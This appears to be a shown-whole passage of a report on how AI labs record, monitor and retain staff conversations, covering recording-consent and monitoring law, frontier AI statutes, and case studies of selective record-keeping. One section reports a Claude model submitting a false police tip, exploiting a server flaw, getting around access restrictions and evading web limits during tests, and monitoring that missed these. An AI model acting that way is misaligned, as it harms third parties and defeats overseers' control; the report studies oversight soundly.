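California, where several leading labs have their headquarters, is stricter. *Section 632* (2024) of the California Penal Code forbids recording a confidential conversation without the consent of everyone in it, whether in person or on a call. A first offence can bring a fine of $2,500 per violation, up to a year in a county jail or a term in state prison. The rule applies to companies as well as individuals.

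A conversation is confidential if the circumstances suggest that any participant wants to keep it among those present, unless the participants should reasonably expect that someone may overhear or record it. A meeting about an unreleased model would normally qualify, but not if the participants knew that the lab records such meetings.

A clear announcement at the start of a conversation protects the lab, because people who stay and keep talking can't easily argue later that they expected no recording. A sentence in the staff handbook offers less protection, because employees may have forgotten it and a visiting customer will never have seen it.

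California has an additional rule for calls that involve a mobile or cordless phone, Penal Code *Section 632.7* (2023). Everyone on such a call must consent to its recording, even if nothing confidential is said, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2021). The California Supreme Court held that this rule binds the people on the call as well as outsiders who listen in, according to the law firm Paul Hastings. That reversed a lower court's decision that the rule bound only outsiders.

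Section 632 also bars the use of illegal recordings as evidence, except to prove that they were made illegally. But the California Supreme Court held in 2019 that criminal courts can admit them. An employee's secret recording of a manager will still be of little use in a civil lawsuit in a California court.

### A call between San Francisco, New York and London

If an employee in New York wants to record a video call with two colleagues from the same lab, one of them in San Francisco, federal law and New York law both allow it with one participant's consent. California's rule requiring everyone's consent still matters because of the colleague in San Francisco. In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the California Supreme Court applied that rule to a company that recorded calls with Californians from its office in Georgia. The New York employee should therefore get consent from everyone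 on the call.

Because one participant is in London, UK law also applies. A participant there can usually record a call for private use without committing an offence. If the lab makes the recording, or the employee makes it for the lab, UK data-protection law applies. The lab then needs a lawful reason to record, and it must tell the London employee what the recording is for and how long it will be kept. Consent is seldom a good enough reason, because an employee may not feel free to refuse. Employers more often rely on a "legitimate interest", which they have to weigh against the employee's privacy.

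The simplest solution is to follow the strictest rule on every point. The lab sends staff a privacy notice before it starts recording calls. At the start of each call, the host says they would like to record, explains why, and asks whether anyone objects. If someone does, the host doesn't record. The host repeats the announcement whenever someone joins late, because that person hasn't yet agreed to be recorded.

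An AI meeting assistant makes consent harder to establish. Argento and Kelley report that most US states require only one participant's consent, while about a dozen require everyone's. Courts have hardly begun to decide whether a tool that only takes notes or writes summaries counts as recording, but Argento and Kelley think they may require consent for at least some of these tools. If the employee who started the assistant leaves early and it keeps running, the lab may be unable to name anyone still in the conversation who agreed to it.

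Assistants that recognise voices can also fall under laws on biometric data, meaning measurements of a person's body or voice. Colorado, Illinois and Texas require employers to get consent before collecting such data, and an Illinois employee can recover up to $5,000 for a violation. A lab can avoid much of this risk by turning off automatic speaker labels if it doesn't need them.

### When US employers may monitor work systems

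US employers have wide freedom to monitor their own computers, email and chat. In *AI & Employee Surveillance*, a podcast from the law firm WilmerHale, the employment lawyer Laura Schneider advises workers to assume that their employer can know whatever they do on its phones and computers. The main federal law on stored messages exempts access that the service's provider authorises, so an employer can generally read old email on a system it runs.

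States add some limits. In New York, an employer that monitors phone calls, email or internet use must tell new employees and get a signed acknowledgement. California gives employees a right to know what personal information their employer collects and how it uses it. No state lets an employer put a camera in a restroom. The consent rules still apply to live conversations, so a lab that may lawfully read its staff's chat messages can break California law by secretly recording them in a meeting room.

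Labour law also restricts monitoring. The National Labor Relations Act protects employees, but not supervisors, who act together to improve their pay or conditions, whether or not they have a union. An employer may not spy on that activity. If researchers start a private channel to organise a petition about working hours, a manager who asks an AI agent to summarise the channel could be breaking the law.

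It is less clear how far this protection extends to ordinary monitoring. WilmerHale cites a case in which the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, ruled against a company that had watched a driver through a truck camera during his lunch break. A federal appeals court overturned that finding in 2024. The Board's chief lawyer had also announced a campaign against intrusive monitoring, but a successor withdrew it in 2025.

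### Can a lab forbid its staff to record?

A US lab can usually ban recording in particular places if it has a good reason, but a ban on recording any conversation at work is legally risky. Labour law may protect employees who record on behalf of a group to document unsafe conditions or a manager's threats.

The Board has changed its approach several times. In 2015 it ruled against Whole Foods, a supermarket chain that barred employees from recording at work without a manager's approval. In 2017 it upheld a ban on cameras at Boeing, which had argued that photographs could expose secrets. In 2023, in a case about the waste company Stericycle, it adopted a test that is harder for employers to pass. If a rule tends to discourage protected activity, the employer must show that the rule serves a substantial business interest and that a narrower rule would not. The Board's majority usually changes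 with the presidency, so a lab should check which test currently applies.

A narrow rule is safer under any of these tests. A rule such as "No phones or recorders in rooms 4 and 5, where we discuss unpublished research" has an obvious purpose and leaves employees free to document a safety hazard elsewhere. A lab in California can also remind staff that secretly recording a confidential conversation is a crime there.

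### Purpose, necessity and notice in Europe

European employers have to justify monitoring that a US employer could often carry out after briefly notifying employees. In the leading case, a Romanian company asked an employee, Bogdan Bărbulescu, to open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers' questions. The company banned all personal use of its equipment, and from 5 to 13 July 2007 it recorded his messages in real time.

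On the last of those days, the company showed Bărbulescu charts of his internet use. He replied that he had used the account only for work. Fifty minutes later, the company handed him a 45-page transcript of his messages to his brother and his fiancée, some of them intimate. It then dismissed him, and the Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

Bărbulescu took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that a state has failed to protect the rights in the European Convention. Seven judges first found no violation. In September 2017, the court's larger Grand Chamber ruled by eleven votes to six that Romania had failed to protect his private life and correspondence (European Court of Human Rights, *Monitoring of an employee’s electronic communications amounted to a breach*, 2017).

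In the judgment itself, the European Court of Human Rights' *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, the judges accepted that companies may check whether employees are doing their jobs. But they held that "an employer's instructions cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". They told national courts to consider six questions:

1. Did the employer tell the employee about the monitoring in advance, and clearly describe it?
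2. How much did the employer monitor, for how long, and how many people saw the results?
3. Did the employer have a legitimate reason? Reading the content of messages needs a stronger one than logging their flow.
4. Could a less intrusive method have achieved the same aim?
5. What happened to the employee as a result, and did the employer use the results for its stated purpose?
6. Were there safeguards, such as a rule against reading content without prior warning?

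The Romanian courts had not properly examined most of these. Bărbulescu knew about the ban on personal use, but apparently nobody had told him in advance that the company might read his messages. A Romanian court had also mentioned the need to protect trade secrets, but the Grand Chamber called this and similar reasons theoretical because nothing suggested that he had put any secrets at risk.

That last point matters to AI labs, which would naturally cite espionage as their reason for monitoring. Thefts from labs show that the danger is real, but a court could still ask why the lab needed to read a particular person's messages. An alert when somebody copies thousands of files would be fairly easy to defend, since it logs the event without reading the content. Permanently transcribing everyone's chats in case one of them is a spy would be much harder to defend. If details of the Tuesday meeting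 had leaked, the lab would have a better case for reading the five participants' work messages from that week, provided it had warned staff that it might do so.

The court has accepted secret monitoring in narrow circumstances. In *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), it found no violation where a supermarket with good reason to suspect serious theft had used hidden cameras for ten days. A lab in Europe that finds a recorder in a room could make a similar argument for temporarily putting a hidden camera there, without audio.

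The convention binds states, so an employee can't sue a lab in that court, but data-protection law applies to the lab directly. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and its UK counterpart, an employer needs a specific purpose, may collect only the data that purpose requires, and must delete the data when it is no longer needed. The employer must also assess the risks in writing before starting intrusive monitoring. Employees can ask for copies of data about themselves, which may include passages in a meeting transcript. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, advises employers to choose the least intrusive method and to use covert monitoring only in exceptional cases, such as suspected crime.

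National laws can be stricter still. In Germany, it is a crime to secretly record someone's private speech, even for a participant in the conversation, so a lab that opens an office in Munich can't simply reuse its London policy.

### Legal hold: when deletion has to stop

A *legal hold* is a duty to stop deleting records that may matter to a lawsuit or investigation. In the United States, it begins when an organisation can reasonably expect a lawsuit, which may be months before anyone files one. A letter from a customer's lawyer or an internal report that a product has injured someone can be enough.

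When someone threatens to sue, a lab has to save the relevant transcripts, chats and notes it already has, including any it controls on employees' own phones, but it doesn't have to start transcribing its meetings. Automatic deletion is ordinarily lawful, but it becomes a problem if nobody switches it off at that point.

If a company loses electronic records because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep them, a federal court can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. If the company meant to deprive the other side of the records, the court can tell the jury to assume they were unfavourable to the company, or decide the case against it. Judges have criticised Google for letting staff chats disappear during litigation. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

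Holds are one reason to keep fewer records in the first place. Argento and Kelley estimate that an hour-long meeting produces about 16 single-spaced pages of transcript. At that rate, a lab that transcribed 500 hours of meetings a week would add 8,000 pages, and lawyers might have to search all of them. Like Thomas and Pregasen, Argento and Kelley favour short default retention periods. They also advise employers to consider keeping AI note-takers out of meetings with lawyers, because a company that sends the conversation to a supplier could lose its right to keep legal advice confidential.

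### What frontier developers must report and keep

Banks and brokers in the United States have to keep many of their staff's business messages, and regulators have fined firms that failed to. AI labs have no comparable duty. The new laws on advanced AI require them to publish documents, report serious incidents and keep certain papers, but not to record or keep their staff's conversations.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers *frontier developers*, companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same thresholds. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according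 to the law firm Davis Polk.

In the EU, the AI Act puts similar duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, normally those trained with more than 10^25 operations. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, explains how providers can meet these duties.

| | Deadline for reporting an incident | What the developer must keep |
|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Unredacted versions of the documents it publishes, for five years |
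| **New York, RAISE Act (from 2027)** | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The same, for five years |
| **EU, AI Act and code of practice** | "Without undue delay"; the code sets deadlines from two to 15 days, depending on the harm | Under the code, safety documentation for ten years and incident data for at least five |

The two state laws define a *critical safety incident* narrowly. It covers theft of model weights or loss of control of a model, if either results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. A recorder hidden in a conference room would probably not count, even if it captured a lab's most valuable methods. The dangerous test result in the Tuesday meeting might not count either, though a large developer would have to summarise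 its assessment of catastrophic risks when it released the model.

The laws don't require a lab to keep conversations, but they give it reasons to keep some. Suppose an engineer posts evidence at 9:00 on Monday that a model has been deceiving the lab's monitoring system. Managers meet at noon on Thursday and conclude that this is a critical safety incident. New York's 72-hour deadline can run from that conclusion or from when the lab learned enough to reasonably believe an incident had occurred. If Monday's message was enough, the deadline passed three hours before the meeting. If not, the lab has until noon on Sunday. The message and a dated minute of the meeting would be the best evidence of what the lab knew and when.

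A lab can also create a record-keeping duty for itself through its published framework. Both state laws allow fines against a large developer that fails to follow its own framework, up to $1 million per violation in California, and in New York up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. If a lab promises in its framework to write down its reasons for every release decision, it has to do so, so it should promise only the records it intends to keep.

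The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as a third state with a law on frontier AI. These state laws may not last. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft US Senate bill would override state AI laws.

### When an employee copies or records evidence

Whistleblower laws usually protect reporting, but protection for how an employee gathered the evidence is much less certain. SB 53, a typical example, forbids a frontier developer from punishing certain employees for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. It has no provision on whether those employees may copy documents or record a meeting as evidence.

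The protection is also limited to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, although others can rely on California's general whistleblower law. The list of people to whom an employee may report does not include journalists or outside safety researchers. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection, as Davis Polk points out.

Secret recording is especially risky for an employee in California. The state lets a participant record secretly to get evidence of a few crimes, such as extortion, bribery and violent felonies, but not of a breach of an AI safety law. An illegal recording could also give the lab a lawful reason to dismiss the employee, and might help it defend the dismissal under SB 53. Once the employee has shown that their report contributed to the dismissal, the lab has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would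 have dismissed them anyway.

The law on copying documents is less clear. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects someone who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It doesn't excuse breaking into files to get the secret. US courts have tended to consider how the employee obtained the documents, who saw them, and whether the employee could have preserved the evidence another way. In *O'Day v. McDonnell Douglas* (1996), a federal appeals court refused to protect an employee who had searched a supervisor's office and copied confidential papers to support a discrimination claim.

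European law is a little more explicit about how whistleblowers obtain information. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, shields people who make a protected report from liability for how they acquired the information, unless acquiring it was a crime in itself. In Britain, the Court of Appeal ruled in *Bolton School v. Evans* (2006) against a teacher who had broken into his school's computer system to show that it was insecure. It held that the school had disciplined him for the break-in and not for reporting the weakness.

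An employee who suspects wrongdoing should therefore speak to a lawyer before copying or recording anything. It is much safer to write down the date, who was present and where a document is kept, so that an investigator can ask for it. This works only if the lab still has the document, which is another reason to suspend deletion as soon as someone reports a serious danger.

### The rules by place

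The table gives the main rules for a large AI lab on 5 December 2026.

| Place | Forbidden | Permitted | Required |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States (federal law)** | Recording other people's conversation when none of them has consented; destroying records to obstruct an investigation | Recording a conversation you take part in, unless you do it to commit a crime or tort; most monitoring of the employer's own systems | A legal hold when a lawsuit is reasonably likely |
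| **California** | Recording a confidential conversation without everyone's consent; punishing safety staff for protected reports | Recording after a clear announcement, if everyone agrees | Incident reports within 15 days or 24 hours; unredacted documents for five years |
| **New York** | Recording a conversation when no participant has consented | Recording with one participant's consent, if everyone is in a one-party state | Notice of electronic monitoring and a signed acknowledgement from new staff; RAISE Act duties from 1 January 2027 |
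| **European Union** | Monitoring staff without a lawful purpose; secretly recording private speech in some countries, including Germany | Monitoring that is necessary, limited and announced; covert monitoring in rare cases, if national law allows it | Privacy notices; written risk assessments for intrusive monitoring; AI Act documentation and incident reports |
| **United Kingdom** | Monitoring staff without a lawful purpose | Recording your own call for private use; monitoring that is necessary, limited and announced | Privacy notices; written risk assessments for intrusive monitoring |

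## What automatic and voluntary recording each capture

The law rarely requires an AI lab to record its conversations, so the lab can usually choose between automatic and voluntary recording. The main argument for automatic recording is that people who control a recorder leave out what matters most. For example, three managers who meet to hide a bad test result are unlikely to take minutes.

Voluntary records have sometimes contained the most damaging evidence in a case, and automatic ones have missed conversations because people had them elsewhere. Most of the evidence on recording comes from governments, police forces and companies in other industries, so a lab has to judge how closely each example resembles its own situation.

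### Three presidents and their tape recorders

John F. Kennedy, Lyndon Johnson and Richard Nixon all taped conversations in the White House. According to the Nixon Library, Kennedy chose what to record, using switches hidden in the furniture of the Oval Office, the Cabinet Room and his bedroom. Johnson also worked his recorders by hand. *The Presidential Recordings of Lyndon B. Johnson* (University of Virginia Press) reports that in his first year he taped up to 29 phone calls a day to keep track of lobbying and political deals. By 1965 he had become more selective. His nearly 850 hours of recordings cover more than 9,400 calls but only 77 meetings.

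Nixon had Johnson's recording equipment removed and relied on note-takers, until he realised that their presence could hinder some conversations. In February 1971 the Secret Service installed a system that recorded without anyone pressing a button. The National Archives' Prologue Magazine explains that Nixon carried a beeper, which put the recorder on standby when he entered a recording area. The tape then ran whenever a microphone picked up a sound.

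Nixon's system recorded 3,400 hours before it shut down in July 1973, or about 1,400 hours a year, compared with about 165 for Johnson. Tom Blanton, director of the National Security Archive, a private research group, told The World (2014) that some of Kennedy's and Johnson's conversations went unrecorded because somebody had to press a button. Archivists therefore have only selections from Kennedy's discussions of the Cuban missile crisis, but a nearly complete set of Nixon's conversations in the Oval Office. Blanton called Nixon's tapes "more honest" and said they even picked up the sound of the cleaners' vacuum.

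They also recorded a conversation on 23 June 1972 in which Nixon agreed that the CIA should ask the FBI to halt its inquiry into the Watergate burglary. He announced his resignation three days after the transcript came out in August 1974. He probably would not have recorded the conversation if he had needed to press a button to do it.

Nixon expected to control the tapes. "I will not be transcribed," he said on the first day of recording, as Hughes recounts in *Nixon’s First Week of Taping*. Very few people knew about the system until an aide, Alexander Butterfield, revealed it under oath. An AI lab in California can't lawfully keep such a system secret from the people it records, and people who know they are being recorded may be less candid.

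Johnson's tapes cast doubt on the strong form of the claim. In May 1964 he recorded himself telling an adviser that he didn't think Vietnam was worth fighting for but saw no way out, and he then escalated the war. He had full control of the recorder and still kept some of the most damaging evidence about his own decisions, perhaps because he thought of the tapes as his.

Automatic recording didn't guarantee a complete record either. Somebody erased 18½ minutes of a Nixon tape made three days after the Watergate burglary. The comparison is good evidence that manual recording leaves large gaps, but weaker evidence that the worst conversations are the ones left out, because nobody can examine what Kennedy and Johnson didn't tape.

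### Ten trials of police body cameras

Body cameras allow a more controlled test because researchers can randomise when officers wear them. Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues (2016), in *Increases in police use of force*, analysed ten trials involving 2,122 officers. Each week the researchers randomly assigned shifts to "cameras on" or "cameras off", for a total of 4,915 shifts.

On camera shifts, officers were supposed to start recording as soon as they left their vehicle to deal with a member of the public, and to tell people they were being recorded. They had to keep recording until the situation had stabilised or they had a suspect in custody. The rule allowed a few exceptions, such as serious sexual violence cases and meetings with informants. On the other shifts, officers were not supposed to wear cameras at all.

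Across the ten trials, cameras made no overall difference to how often officers used force, but the results varied widely from place to place. The researchers then grouped the trials by how well officers had followed the rule. Some police departments said they had let officers decide when to record. Elsewhere, the researchers checked daily logs or camera data, such as footage from a shift that should have had none.

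| What officers did | Trials | Officers | Use of force on camera shifts, compared with other shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the recording rule | 3 | 160 | 37% lower |
| Chose when to record on camera shifts, but followed the rule on other shifts | 3 | 315 | 71% higher |
| Chose when to record on all shifts | 4 | 1,647 | No detectable difference |

Ariel and colleagues concluded that cameras can reduce the use of force if officers have little say over when to turn them on. They recommended that cameras stay on for the whole shift.

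The main objection is that the researchers randomised which shifts used cameras, but not which police forces followed the rule. Comparing camera shifts with other shifts within one trial is fair, but the forces that followed the rule may have differed in other ways from those that didn't. For example, strict supervisors might make officers both more likely to record and more restrained once the cameras are on.

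The compliant group was also small, with three trials, two of which had 23 and 22 officers. The uncertainty around the 37% figure ranges from a slight reduction to nearly twice the estimate, on the statistical scale the researchers used. The data on force came from officers' own reports. An officer who knows footage exists may be more careful to report a struggle, which would make force seem to rise on camera shifts even if it hadn't.

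Ariel and colleagues say the cause of the 71% increase is unclear. They suggest that officers may turn on a camera when an encounter is already becoming aggressive, and that doing so may provoke the suspect further. If so, voluntary recording captured some of the most serious moments and missed how they began. Similarly, if the chair of a lab meeting starts the transcript only when an argument breaks out, it could miss the decision that caused the argument.

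Later studies have made the effect of cameras look smaller. In *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019) randomly assigned 2,224 officers in Washington, D.C., to wear cameras or go without. They found no detectable effect on force or complaints, although the department required officers to record their encounters. In *Body-worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior*, Lum, Koper and colleagues (2020) reviewed 30 studies and found no consistent effect on force. They added that limiting officers' discretion might reduce force, but that this needed further testing.

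The police trials give an AI lab only modest support for automatic recording, because they measured how officers behaved but didn't count how many serious incidents each kind of recording missed.

### Google's history button

Google let its employees decide whether to keep their chats, and several courts have examined what happened. A Justice Department filing from the government's case over Google's search business says employees used a button labelled "history". With history on, Google generally kept a chat for 30 days to 18 months, and with it off, the chat disappeared after 24 hours.

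The filing argues that Google knew employees often used "off the record" chats for sensitive topics. It also says Google kept deleting these chats after it expected a lawsuit, throughout the government's investigation, and for more than two years after the government sued, until 8 February 2023. Google had long been under a legal hold by then, and had told the affected employees to turn history on for relevant chats but left them to judge which chats were relevant.

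Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Google in 2020 over its Android app store. In March 2023 the judge, James Donato, found that Google had failed to take reasonable steps to keep chats and had meant to keep relevant evidence out of the case. At the trial he told jurors that they could, but didn't have to, assume the missing chats would have hurt Google. Edelman's *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful* quotes Donato calling this a "reasonable and proportionate remedy". The jury found for Epic in December 2023.

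Judges in the government's two cases criticised Google but did not punish it for the chats:

| Case | Judge and date | Finding on the chats | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Games, app store | James Donato, 2023 | Google intentionally failed to keep evidence | The jury could assume the missing chats were unfavourable |
| US government, search | Amit Mehta, August 2024 | A company that leaves preservation to employees acts "at its own peril" | None, because a penalty would not have changed the result |
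| US government, advertising technology | Leonie Brinkema, April 2025 | Google's conduct might well deserve a penalty | None at that stage, because the surviving evidence was enough to find Google liable |

Google lost all three cases at trial, at least in part. Edelman reports that in May 2025 plaintiffs in another case, in New York, asked for permission to seek an instruction like Donato's over the chats.

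These rulings are the best evidence that people who control a record use it selectively, because judges could read surviving messages in which employees discussed what to write and where. But nobody can recover the deleted chats or know how many were incriminating. Many were probably routine. History was off by default in one-to-one chats, so an employee who never changed the setting would have lost all of those chats, regardless of their content.

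Letting employees decide which chats to keep can also hurt an innocent company. If a few researchers at an AI lab forget to save chats about a dangerous model, the lab may be unable to prove that they merely forgot. Once a dispute is likely, the lab is safer taking the decision away from employees, as Google eventually did.

### Bank employees who texted on their own phones

American banks and brokers automatically archive much of their business email and chat because regulators require them to keep these messages. Many employees discussed business on WhatsApp or by text on their own phones instead. This is *off-channel communication*, work talk on a channel the organisation doesn't record.

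In December 2021 JPMorgan agreed to pay penalties of $125 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and $75 million to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). In September 2022 the SEC announced penalties of $1.1 billion against 16 more Wall Street firms for the same failing, and the CFTC added about $700 million. By the end of 2024, the SEC alone had charged more than 100 firms and imposed more than $2 billion in penalties.

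Supervisors and senior executives were involved, including some responsible for making junior staff follow the rules. In the 2022 cases, firms gathered messages from the personal phones of a sample of employees. They could not have found the problem by searching their own archives, because the missing messages were never saved there.

The penalties show that a lot of business talk took place outside the archives, but not that bankers used other channels because of the archiving. A client who sends a text expects a text back, and employees in industries without recording rules also use WhatsApp for work. The regulators punished firms for failing to keep the messages, whatever was in them, so the size of the fines doesn't show how much wrongdoing the messages contained.

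Still, an automatic recorder covers only certain channels, and people can quickly switch to another. An AI lab that transcribes every video call should expect some employees to talk in the car park instead. Those with something to hide have the strongest reason to do so, so automatic recording can develop the same bias as voluntary recording, though to a lesser degree. An event log may reveal the change. If a project's chat channel goes quiet in the week that a safety test fails, somebody could ask where the discussion went.

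### Private notes and formal records in Musk v. OpenAI

Voluntary records can include even the worst material, as Elon Musk's case against OpenAI shows. Greg Brockman chose to keep a diary, and it contained a damaging entry about whether the founders had misled Musk. The Ringer (2026) quotes another entry, in which Brockman wondered when he would be free to "truly own my destiny".

People may leave motives and doubts out of meeting minutes that colleagues will read, but record them in a private diary. A lab can't rely on such diaries, though, because few executives keep candid ones. Those who do also expose themselves more than colleagues who write nothing, since a court may learn more about their motives.

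The formal records in Musk v. Altman seem to have lacked a clear written promise that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported no "smoking-gun document, text message, or legal contract" after two weeks of testimony. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers remarked that the trial came down to whom the jurors would believe. If the founders and Musk had signed a page in 2015 stating what his donations were for, the jury would have had much less need to weigh texts and diary entries.

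Even the private records didn't settle whether anyone had broken a promise, because the jury never had to decide that question. According to Michigan Public (2026), an advisory jury of nine found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed and dismissed the case.

When OpenAI's board announced in November 2023 that it had removed Sam Altman as chief executive, it said only that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". In a deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had sat on the board, described a 52-page memo he had sent to the independent directors. Much of its evidence was screenshots from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he worried that it would leak.

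The board's minutes may have contained more than the public announcement. But the memo shows why voluntary records are unpredictable. Its author wrote down his reasons in far more detail than the company gave publicly, then chose a format meant to leave no lasting copy. Lawyers could question him about it two years later only because a copy survived.

### An illustration with 1,000 meetings

Some invented numbers show how much selective recording might matter. Suppose a lab holds 1,000 meetings in a year, and in 10 of them people agree to something improper, such as hiding a test result from the board. Suppose also that automatic recording captures 95% of meetings and misses the rest because of technical faults, while voluntary recording captures 60% of ordinary meetings but only 20% of improper ones.

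| | Automatic recording | Voluntary recording |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meetings on record, out of 990 | 940.5 | 594 |
| Improper meetings on record, out of 10 | 9.5 | 2 |
| Improper meetings as a share of the record | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Improper meetings with no record | 0.5 | 8 |

These figures are averages, so they aren't all whole numbers. Automatic recording captures almost five times as many improper meetings as voluntary recording does. Anyone who used the voluntary archive to estimate how common misconduct is would underestimate it, because improper meetings' share of the archive is only a third of their share of all meetings. If each improper meeting has an independent 20% chance of leaving a record, there is an 11% chance that the voluntary archive contains none of them.

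Concealment accounts for only part of the difference. If people recorded improper meetings as often as ordinary ones, voluntary recording would capture 6 of the 10. Automatic recording would still capture 3.5 more because it doesn't rely on people to remember. Even a lab with entirely honest staff would therefore lose many records under a voluntary system.

A missing record is weak evidence against the people in the meeting. Under the voluntary system, 404 meetings leave no record, and 8 of those (about 2%) are improper. That is twice the rate for all meetings, but a manager who assumed every unrecorded meeting was improper would be wrong 98% of the time.

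The example so far assumes that nobody reacts to automatic recording by moving elsewhere, which the bank cases make doubtful. If half of the improper meetings moved to a café, automatic recording would capture 4.75 of them, still more than twice as many as voluntary recording. Its advantage would disappear only if about 79% of them moved:

**9.5 × (1 − 0.79) ≈ 2**

Nobody has measured that share in an AI lab, but it probably depends on the kind of misconduct. Two people who plan a fraud can easily meet elsewhere, but a team of 15 that gradually talks itself into ignoring a warning may never think its meetings are improper, so it would have no reason to leave the recorded call. Automatic recording is probably most useful against that kind of collective mistake.

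Automatic recording captures 7.5 more improper meetings than voluntary recording, but also 346.5 more ordinary ones. The lab therefore stores about 46 more ordinary meetings for each additional improper one, and a thief could steal any of these recordings.

### Records that nobody reads

A recording of an improper meeting has no effect until somebody finds it. Anthropic had this problem in 2026 with the logs of an AI model's actions.

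On 18 July, Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invented tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a police tip form. The model filled it in, writing that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" nearby, although the website gave no description of the killer. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions didn't rule out submitting forms.

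Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). That was 72 days after the test. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, and that they then found the tip in their own records. Their system had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. Both organisations had therefore stored the same false statement automatically, but nobody at either noticed it for ten weeks. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

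The tip was one of several incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026. In others, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web access. Anthropic judged the cases it had found to have had "minimal real-world impact". It turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

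A deliberate search can also miss things. Earlier in the summer, Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases where Claude had broken into real systems, and found three. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the scan had overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, and it contained a fourth break-in that had been on record since January.

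Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others as serious. At one minute per transcript, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read just the flagged ones.

Anthropic published those results on 9 September, almost three weeks before it found the police tip. The tip may have been in a set of logs that the search didn't cover, or the reviewers may have passed over it because it was much less serious than a break-in. Either way, a search for one kind of misconduct is poor evidence that the archive contains no other kind.

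In the example of 1,000 meetings, if a compliance officer reviews the archive by reading 50 of the 950 automatic transcripts at random, there is about a 60% chance that none of them comes from an improper meeting. If an AI model instead read all 950, correctly flagging 80% of the improper meetings and wrongly flagging 5% of the ordinary ones, it would flag about 55 meetings, including seven or eight improper ones. The officer could read those 55 in about the same time as the random sample.

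However, the result depends heavily on the invented 80%, and a lab shouldn't rely on a supplier's estimate of that figure. It can test the review much as it would test a sweep team, by adding made-up transcripts of improper meetings to a copy of the archive and counting how many the reviewers find. These transcripts should vary in how obvious they are, because people who hide a test result seldom use the word "hide", and a model that catches only the obvious cases would do well on an easy test but badly on the real archive.

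## How being recorded changes what people say

A record can change a meeting even if nobody reads it, because speakers think about who might read it. They may prepare more carefully, keep their doubts to themselves, or save the real discussion for another time. The best evidence comes from the committee that sets US interest rates, because economists can compare what its members said before and after they learned that the public would read their words.

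### Why a future reader matters to a speaker

Economists explain these reactions by *career concerns*, meaning that speakers care what outsiders will think of their ability. A record gives outsiders more to judge by, so speakers gain more from preparing, an effect economists call *discipline*. A record also makes it riskier to be the only person who turns out to be wrong, so speakers who are unsure of their ability tend to agree with the group, which is called *conformity*. Very confident speakers may instead exaggerate their disagreements to look clever.

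Both pressures should usually be stronger for newcomers. Let *k* stand for how much outsiders already know about a speaker, and *e* for how much they learn from one more meeting. Outsiders who weigh evidence sensibly will base this share of their opinion on the meeting:

**weight on the new evidence = e / (k + e)**

If a published transcript raises e from 1 to 4, the weight rises from 50% to 80% for a newcomer with k = 1, but only from about 5% to 17% for a veteran with k = 20. So the newcomer gains more by preparing well and loses more by making a mistake.

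People can also hold the real debate before a recorded meeting, then use the meeting to read out what they agreed, much as bankers moved business talk to their own phones.

### How the Federal Reserve's committee learned of its transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee sets monetary policy for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. It normally meets eight times a year. Its 19 members are seven governors in Washington and the presidents of 12 regional banks. Only 12 vote at a time, but all 19 join the discussion.

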